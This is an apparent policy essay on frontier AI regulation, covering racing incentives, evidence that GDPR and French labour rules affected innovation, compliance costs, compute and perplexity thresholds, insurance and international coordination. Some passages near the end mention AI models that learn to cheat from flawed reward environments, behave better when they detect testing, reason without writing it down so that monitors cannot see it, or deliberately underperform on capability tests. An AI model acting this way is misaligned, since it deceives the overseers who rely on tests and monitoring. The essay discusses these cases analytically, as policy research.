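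Companies hurry mostly because a rival might arrive first and win the market. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Without the prize for arriving first, a company would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, even though it considers only its own share of the danger.

If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Audits that don't limit how fast companies move don't end the race. Gan applies this to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. The accord's audits could still encourage safety work, but even if every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

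These results can't persuade someone who thinks the danger is small, because the model assumes it is very large. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't explain why companies would race as fast as Gan assumes. The 69-month figure also depends on safety research making steady progress for nearly six years, and on the danger ending once the strongest AI is complete.

A safety rule doesn't have to slow development. In Gan's model of how companies divide their computing power, a regulator moves some of it from paying customers to safety research without reducing work on new capabilities. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period. An initial risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. A company or government worried about China could accept this more easily than a pause, because it wouldn't delay any models.

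All of this assumes that companies obey the law and that officials can tell safety research from capability research, which is often difficult. If either assumption fails, the law might reduce the risk less while slowing growth just as much. In the one-step example, the person with bounded utility supported a law that left people twice as rich as today instead of four times as rich, because it cut the risk from 10% to 5%. If the law cut the risk only to 7%, they should oppose it, because the risk would have to fall below about 6.5% to justify the lost growth. A law that cost almost nothing would be worth having even if it removed only a small part of the risk.

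## What studies show about regulation and innovation

How much a safety law would cost is partly an empirical question. Economists have studied how companies responded to other laws, mostly on employment, privacy and pollution. None of these closely resembles a frontier AI law, but the studies show which features of a rule do the most damage, and to which companies.

### The fiftieth employee

French companies that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how such duties affect innovation. They followed 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007 and counted their patents. Larger firms are normally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with one drops suddenly just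 below 50 employees.

That drop could have other causes, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose, which gave them more reason to innovate. Most firms innovated more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. This lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, which would leave the country about 2% poorer after 20 years. They estimate a total loss of at least 2.2% of consumption. If people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, as Charles Jones assumes, they should accept that loss to remove about 0.4 percentage points of extinction risk.

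The 5.7% figure depends on the model, and the sample leaves out the largest French companies. The evidence that firms avoid growing past a threshold is stronger because it appears in both the patent counts and the response to demand. That is a reason to look closely at any AI law that applies only above a certain size.

### What followed Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and it allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Opponents of AI regulation often cite it as a warning.

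Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so at least some of the missing apps would have found users. The economists estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

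However, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store around the same time, and that more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in March, well before GDPR applied. Apple's store, also subject to GDPR, had no similar drop. The app study had no control group, partly because GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based.

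The "third of all apps" figure is therefore probably much too high. A survey of 650 German developers in the same study is more convincing, because Google's purge can't explain the answers. One developer in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may understate the damage, since developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer.

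*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those elsewhere between 2014 and 2019. It used a difference-in-differences design, which measures whether deals changed more in the EU than in places without its data protection law, GDPR. After GDPR took effect, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. First-round deals, which get new companies started, fell by 17.8%. Foreign investors pulled back more than domestic ones. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports a larger effect for young companies, about 30% for those up to three years old.

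ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) describes a 26% fall in investment, but the figure, which comes from Jia and colleagues, refers to the number of deals. It is also a relative fall. European venture investment kept growing until 2021, even as Europe fell further behind.

A relative figure can also exaggerate the loss if investors move their money. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and ten of them move from Europe to the United States. Europe has lost 10% of its deals but now has 18% fewer than the United States. Such moves probably don't explain the whole fall, because Jia and colleagues found a similarly large one when they compared Europe with the rest of the world. A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors partly made up for their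 retreat by joining deals that Europeans led.

GDPR may have slowed medical research too. Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) quotes a study of drug companies before and after the law. Afterwards, companies that had relied more on European trial sites started fewer clinical trials and enrolled fewer patients than those that had relied on them less. Many people who oppose AI regulation fear this kind of unintended effect.

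In *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the whole literature and concluded that GDPR was significantly harming innovation in Europe, though they had expected modest effects at most. They also rejected several well-known results, including the one on apps, and noted that most of the quantified effects are small. Those estimates mostly stop around 2021, and German companies have reported more abandoned projects since then, so the harm may have grown.

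### Less innovation, or different innovation

A law can change the kind of innovation companies pursue without changing the total amount. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, compared German firms whose managers said data protection affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said it did not. They found that GDPR had no significant effect on total innovation, but the share of sales from incremental innovations rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical innovations (products new to the market) fell by 0.9 points. Small and young firms accounted for most of the shift.

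The French labour rules reduced only minor inventions. A firm that is going to cross the 50-employee threshold wants an invention big enough to take it well past that size, so a small improvement isn't worth the trouble. GDPR had the opposite effect. It made firms reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer people to develop new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that some of these "improvements" were just the changes firms needed to make to comply. Either way, the two sets of rules affected innovation so differently that it makes little sense to quote one percentage for the effect of "regulation".

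Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, make the strongest statistical case that Europe's rules do little harm to innovation. They found that European patent applications in the relevant field did not fall after GDPR, the Green Deal or the AI Act. They also compared research spending as a share of GDP in 33 countries, and attributed only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States to regulation, and far more to fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding.

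These results are weaker than they look. A law can do a lot of harm to innovation even if patenting keeps growing. European privacy patents grew by 23% after GDPR, while American ones grew by 47%. Europe's grew faster when Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents involving several countries, which tend to be more valuable. But a privacy law creates demand for privacy technology, so these patents are poor evidence of whether the law kept other apps and companies from appearing. The 2% figure is based on a general index of product-market regulation, not a measure of privacy or AI rules. The AI test compares earlier years with 2021, when the Commission had only just proposed the AI Act.

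Some regulation seems to encourage innovation. In the 1990s, the Harvard economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, which can repay some or all of the cost of complying. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation and that flexible rules could increase it. It is much less clear whether the inventions pay for themselves. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 publications on the subject because researchers had reached little consensus.

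Unsurprisingly, rules against pollution lead to more technology for reducing it. An AI safety law might similarly move researchers from making models more capable to monitoring and controlling them. Amodei would consider that a success, but an investor who thinks the danger is imaginary would consider it a waste of talented people. They could agree on how the law had changed research and still disagree about whether it had harmed innovation.

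The evidence for flexible rules may not transfer to AI either. GDPR is also flexible, since it sets out principles and lets companies decide how to meet them, yet about 80% of German companies in a survey by the trade association BitKom called legal uncertainty a key challenge. A factory can measure its emissions after trying any method it likes, but a company often can't tell whether its use of data is lawful until a regulator decides. Frontier AI is closer to the data case, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk of loss of control. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by letting developers write their own safety frameworks, but it therefore requires less of them.

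### Safety rules and trust

Supporters of regulation often argue that some industries needed strict rules to win the public's trust. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use aviation as an example. In 1959 an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure. The odds are now about 1 in 29 million, and the paper credits increasingly strict safety regulation for much of the improvement.

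Aircraft also became safer because engineers developed better engines, navigation and radar, so regulation doesn't explain all of the improvement. The industry grew enormously under strict approval rules, but nobody knows how much faster or slower it would have grown without them.

Medicines are a more useful comparison because researchers have tried to measure how much the rules held back new drugs. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The United States had few cases because an official at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it. In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law, and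 that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Still, the stricter approval process probably did delay some good medicines, although the older one had prevented a disaster in the United States.

The argument that safety rules win customers' trust is weaker for extinction risk than for drugs. Patients avoid a medicine that might harm them, so a company gains customers by proving that its product is safe. But people who use a reckless developer's chatbot are in no more danger of extinction than people who don't, so they have little selfish reason to pay more for a careful rival's. Safety rules might therefore bring AI companies few extra customers. Customers' weak incentive to choose careful developers is also a reason to have rules, since the market won't reward enough caution without them.

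There isn't much evidence that GDPR increased trust, either. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of the question, with a negative result, and note that people routinely give their data to companies they say they distrust. A better commercial argument for AI regulation is that it might prevent a disaster that would lead governments to impose much harsher rules.

### What compliance might cost a frontier developer

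GDPR applies to almost every company in Europe, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place most of their duties on a few developers with revenue above $500 million. The cost of these duties, such as writing a safety framework or setting up incident reporting, doesn't depend much on how many customers a company has, so it is a much smaller share of a large company's revenue.

A 2021 study for the European Commission gives a rough idea of the scale, though it covers a different part of the AI Act. It estimated that setting up a quality management system for a "high-risk" AI product, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. Frontier developers have to look for much stranger dangers, so their costs should be higher. But even ten times the upper estimate would be less than 1% of $500 million.

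Suppose, more pessimistically, that a developer needs 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. A company with 100 times the revenue might need five times as many people. The table compares these costs with the cost of a one-month delay to a new model that would raise the company's revenue by half. All figures are illustrative.

| Annual revenue | Yearly compliance cost | Share of revenue | Revenue lost in a month's delay |
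|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10 million | 200% | $0.2 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% | $21 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | 0.1% | $2.1 billion |

The $10 million is also small compared with the cost of building a model. SB 53 applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. This doesn't include salaries or failed experiments.

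Some developers would do part of the compliance work even without SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* advises companies to consider the law together with the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the two are similar. A developer that already tests and documents its models for Europe can probably reuse much of that work in California.

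Disclosure laws therefore seem unlikely to seriously slow down frontier developers. Paperwork is hardest on small companies, but a compulsory wait costs the largest companies far more money because they have more revenue at stake. A law like the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, could cost a leading developer billions of dollars if officials were slow. Neither the French study nor the GDPR studies measure the cost of delay, so the history of drug approval is probably a better guide.

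A revenue threshold could also discourage growth, as France's 50-employee rule does. A company that keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit would need another $50 million in revenue to cover $10 million of compliance costs, so a developer that expected to level off between $500 million and $550 million might prefer to stay just below the $500 million threshold. But AI companies' revenues can grow very quickly, and a company that expects to reach $2 billion has no reason to stop at $499 million. The effect should be small unless the duties become much more expensive.

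### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, too short a time for a reliable verdict. CNIL (2025), France's privacy regulator, notes that studying a law's economic effects requires the law to have reached its full effect and evidence of what would have happened without it. SB 53 meets neither condition. Some of its provisions take effect later, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and no obvious group of similar frontier developers outside the law can serve as a comparison.

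Counting delayed releases wouldn't reliably measure SB 53's effect. The Commerce Department's June order and the later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had other causes, and they could easily obscure a much smaller effect of the state law.

Relocations would be hard to interpret too. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas but still served customers in California would probably remain subject to SB 53, so avoiding the law would be a poor reason to move. Investment would be a better test. Jia and colleagues could compare a large number of deals in many countries, but SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, so one large funding round could outweigh any effect of the law. Neither opponents nor supporters can yet show whether the law has harmed investment.

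### Start-ups and open-weight models

Opponents of frontier AI laws worry most about companies that the laws don't directly target. In 2023, CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* warned that rules could become "moats" that protect established companies from new competitors. The fall in deals after GDPR was largest among young companies, which gives this fear some support.

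Under SB 53, however, a start-up with $5 million in revenue is exempt from most of the duties even if it trains a very large model, which few start-ups can afford to do. If anything, the exemption gives start-ups a slight advantage over the leading companies. Requiring approval for every advanced model would be much harder on newcomers, because they would have to pay for tests and wait for a decision before earning anything.

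Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many of them build on a larger company's model. If complying with regulation cost that company $50 million on revenue of $50 billion, and it passed on the full cost, its prices would rise by only 0.1%. A delay in releasing a new model would do more damage, because start-ups planning to build on it would have to wait. Investors might also hold back if they expected lawmakers to lower the threshold later. Jia and colleagues think uncertainty about GDPR was one reason for the fall in European deals, and clear rules with a stable threshold would reduce that problem.

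SB 53 might also help some small developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law calls for a public computing cluster. Access to cheap computing could be worth more to a start-up than anything it would lose from the law, but this benefit depends on the state funding the cluster.

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for regulation. Publishing a safety framework is no more of a burden for an open developer than for a closed one. But an open developer gives up control of its model on release, so a law requiring it to monitor users, restore safeguards or withdraw the model would effectively ban publishing the weights.

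Liability could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer expects a model to lead to $5 million in damages. If it earns $100 million by selling access, it will probably still release the model. But if it planned to give the weights away and earn nothing directly, it may decide not to publish them. Start-ups and university researchers who would have used the model for free would have to do without it, and a count of the developer's compliance costs would not include their loss.

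GDPR is a poor guide to the size of this loss because it doesn't restrict publishing software in the same way. Regulating open models also has a larger potential safety benefit than regulating closed ones, which a developer can still withdraw. One compromise would be to require tests before publication and limit liability to developers who skip the tests or ignore the results. That would preserve most open releases, but its safety would depend on the quality of the tests.

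## Whether law can keep pace with AI

A test that works on this year's AI models may be useless by the time a law requires it. This problem, in which technology changes faster than law can respond, is called regulatory lag. People often cite it as a reason not to regulate new technology, and AI is changing unusually fast.

### Why law falls behind

The law is slowest to respond to AI when a new statute has to pass Congress. Amodei points out that four years ago AI models could hardly program at all and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. It still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. States have moved faster. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had enacted only one AI law in 2016 but more than 131 by 2024. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than a year. Officials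 who already have legal powers can act much faster still. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order.

Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and no central planner can collect it. Applied to AI, his argument implies that officials are likely to misjudge both what a rule costs and what it prevents. Their record so far isn't encouraging. Migineishvili and colleagues found that reports from 18 state AI committees emphasised benefits and tended to discuss risks only briefly and vaguely.

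But Hayek's argument applies less well to frontier AI than to the price of bread, because a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and a law can require them to disclose it. The harder problem is that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and leaving the decision to them doesn't solve that.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to say how. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing course is expensive. Early rules may therefore target the wrong thing, which is one reason Amodei asked only for disclosure until this year.

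People disagree about whether the slowness of lawmaking is a reason to regulate AI early or to wait. Suppose a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement, and a new danger will appear in two. If legislators start now, the public will be unprotected for one year, rather than the three years it would be if they waited for the danger to appear. That is a reason to start early. But a law drafted now would rest on guesses about a danger nobody has seen, which is a reason to wait.

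One option is to legislate early and let regulators change the details later. This fits Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct. Because extinction is irreversible and a legislature can repeal a bad rule, though perhaps slowly, anyone who thinks the risk is more than negligible has a reason to start early, as long as the law is easy to change.

### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI by use. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which are not built for one particular use.

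OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by adding duties for the models behind such chatbots, and that December negotiators agreed on the present rules, which include extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act became law in August 2024. Europe was lucky, because if ChatGPT had appeared two years later, legislators would have had to amend a law they had already passed.

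They soon had to reopen it anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The EU agreed to new dates in 2026, which gives this timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
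| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

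The oldest rules in the EU's AI Act, on applications such as hiring software, will take effect last, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The duties on general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. This supports the complaint that early rules miss their target. But it is also a problem for Andrew Ng and others who would rather regulate applications than models, because the rules on applications are the late ones. Those rules depend on detailed standards for many kinds of product, while the rules on models cover relatively few companies.

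Even 32 months is a long time in AI. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission could not yet fine model developers. It gained that power weeks later.

### Why laws count operations

Most lawmakers used training compute to define which models the new rules covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why. Larger training runs had produced more capable models, and many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. A threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford such large runs.

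A developer can estimate the number of operations needed to train a model before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations.

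Both common thresholds for training compute date from late 2023. In October, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any known model had used. Two months later, EU negotiators chose 10^25, a level that GPT-4 had probably passed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California and New York used the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

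On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

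Under California's SB 53, a company that trains one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer. But when it releases a model below the threshold, however capable, it doesn't have to publish the reports that the law requires for each new frontier model. Legislators chose the threshold without knowing how much compute companies' models used, since AI companies usually keep that secret. The gap in knowledge that worried Hayek did real damage here, and a simple reporting duty could have closed it.

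The gap in coverage may widen. Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Developers would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments and generating training data, but most of it would not count under a law that measures each training run separately.

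Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently, though he admits he can't see rivals' figures.

A lower threshold would also cover many more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, which would cover only about 15 new models a year. But a rising threshold would make the problem of efficient models worse. If one company trained a much larger model, the threshold would rise, and smaller models would escape the rules even though they were just as dangerous as before.

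Some computing operations also improve a model more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI used less than a tenth as much computing to train its o1 model to reason as it had used to pretrain GPT-4o. The reasoning training seems to have improved the model far more per operation, so the total number of training operations can badly understate what a model can do.

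### What a speed limit should measure

Any attempt to limit the pace of frontier AI development faces the same difficulty, because companies can't agree on a limit unless they agree on how to measure that pace. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure based on pretraining.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over all the tokens in the test text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A loss of about 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For both measures, lower is better.

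In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

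Loss has advantages for this purpose. Models eventually get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark, which then can't measure further progress, but loss has stayed informative for years. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall might be a sign of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Such a warning may already be due. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70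 about two and a half months later, far sooner than Congress could pass a law.

That forecast could easily be wrong. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the apparent acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured it. But if the acceleration is real, it shows how quickly advice to legislators can go out of date. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to other methods. Those methods did become important, but a legislature that had stopped paying attention to pretraining would have had to return to it within two years.

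Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows. OpenAI's older models illustrate this well. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, as reported by 机器之心:

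| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Loss also barely changed across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is a convincing case against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki also wanted to use "other measurements".

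Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the loss figure. Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. It could change how training ends or train the model partly on a different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose little business. To get a low capability score, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

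*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could evade a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

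Even if companies report their loss per token honestly, the figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, the loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token but 0.6 when it is two. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a common limit than they are. This is the easiest problem to fix, because an outside body could give every company the same test text and measure loss per character.

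Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards riskier training. Unable to improve pretraining, they would put smaller models through much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how any one of them awards points can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. The smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest 2.67, where lower is better.

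That is thin evidence for such an important claim. It comes from four models made by one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that the largest was the best at detecting tests, so it may have behaved better only because it detected that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining is also risky because it helps models reason without writing anything down. Kaplan expects the models that monitor them to improve too, but nobody knows which will improve faster.

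In practice, Kaplan's position is fairly close to that of Larsen and colleagues. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research done by AI. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they suspect that reinforcement learning could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, so the limit might not work for long.

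Another option is to restrict the research instead of the models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Unlike a limit on finished models, this would slow the discovery of better algorithms. Auditors would have to classify the work on huge numbers of chips, though Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power.

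Given how new all these measures are, it would be a mistake to write any one of them permanently into law.

### Laws that can change

The usual remedy is for a legislature to set the goal and let an agency set the numbers. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk. When the Commission changes the threshold, the Parliament and member states have three months to object. That is quick for lawmaking but longer than OpenAI might need to reach Pachocki's range. California gave its officials less power. Starting in 2027, a state department will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

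A regulator with delegated powers needs the legal authority to act within days in an emergency and staff who understand the technology. In the United States, Congress would also have to spell out what the regulator may change, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Every extra power gives officials more room to favour some companies over others.

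Amodei would let the government license private evaluators, an approach known as "regulatory markets". The government would set the standard, and evaluators would compete to find the best way to test whether it is met. They could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and improve their methods without waiting for a new rule.

The risk is that evaluators compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to companies, paying the evaluators from a levy on the industry, and withdrawing the licences of any that missed serious faults. It would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluation. The evaluators would also need access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access to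 embedded evaluators, but no American law yet guarantees it.

Compulsory insurance could adapt faster, because an insurer can change its prices every year. An insurer that estimates a 1% annual chance of paying out $10 billion has to charge at least $100 million a year. If better containment halves that chance and the insurer lowers the premium to match, the developer saves $50 million a year, which gives it a reason to invest in containment even if no official has thought of requiring it.

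Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh this carelessness. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks they are most likely to do so for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already push companies to make their products safe. Trout therefore recommends requiring cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers would be barred from using insurers they own outright, which would have little reason to be strict.

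For liability insurance to reduce AI risk, courts must be willing to hold developers liable, and the insurer must have enough money to pay claims and enough information to set a price. None of these conditions would hold for extinction. An insurer also can't lose more than the policy limit, so it has no more financial reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a $10 billion accident. Insurance could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because a developer that prevents small escapes by AI systems may also prevent large ones.

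Laws could instead regulate models by their measured capabilities. A model that could design a pathogen or do most of the work of AI research would face strict duties, however little computing went into it. This deals directly with the problem that McCandlish described, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. A low compute threshold could serve as an easy first filter. For instance, every model above 10^25 operations might need a test, and the results alone would determine what else its developer had to do. The tests would have to detect models that deliberately underperform, and take place before a company used the model internally.

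Expiry dates address the opposite worry, that a bad rule will last forever. If a law ends after three years unless it is renewed, legislators have to reconsider it. But a legislature that is slow to update laws can also be slow to renew them. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had broad support, but Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025 and revived it about six weeks later. A similar gap in a rule on frontier AI could give a company time to start training a model that the rule would have stopped.

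It would be safer to let only the details of a law expire and keep the underlying duty. For example, a compute threshold might be due for replacement after two years but stay in force until the regulator chose a new one. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would probably prefer the whole law to expire, so that its supporters would have to make their case again.

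## Whether rules must be international

Even if Congress updated its AI laws every month, they would not bind a developer in Beijing. People who otherwise disagree about AI therefore often agree that national rules aren't enough. Supporters of a halt fear that another country would build the dangerous system anyway, while opponents of regulation fear that China would build it first and dominate everyone else.

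Development could also move abroad. Moving a finished model is easy, since one with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Training is harder to move because it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these, a Taiwanese company makes them, and the American government already restricts their export. A developer that moved to a small country to avoid American law might still need American permission to buy its chips. But the export restrictions do little to restrain China, which has its own AI companies and increasingly makes its own chips.

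### What one country can achieve alone

If the United States slowed down alone, it might lose its lead without making anyone safer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tests this worry by adding a second country, six months behind, to the scenario from his work on domestic rules. The original scenario lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, the global risk rises to 80%.

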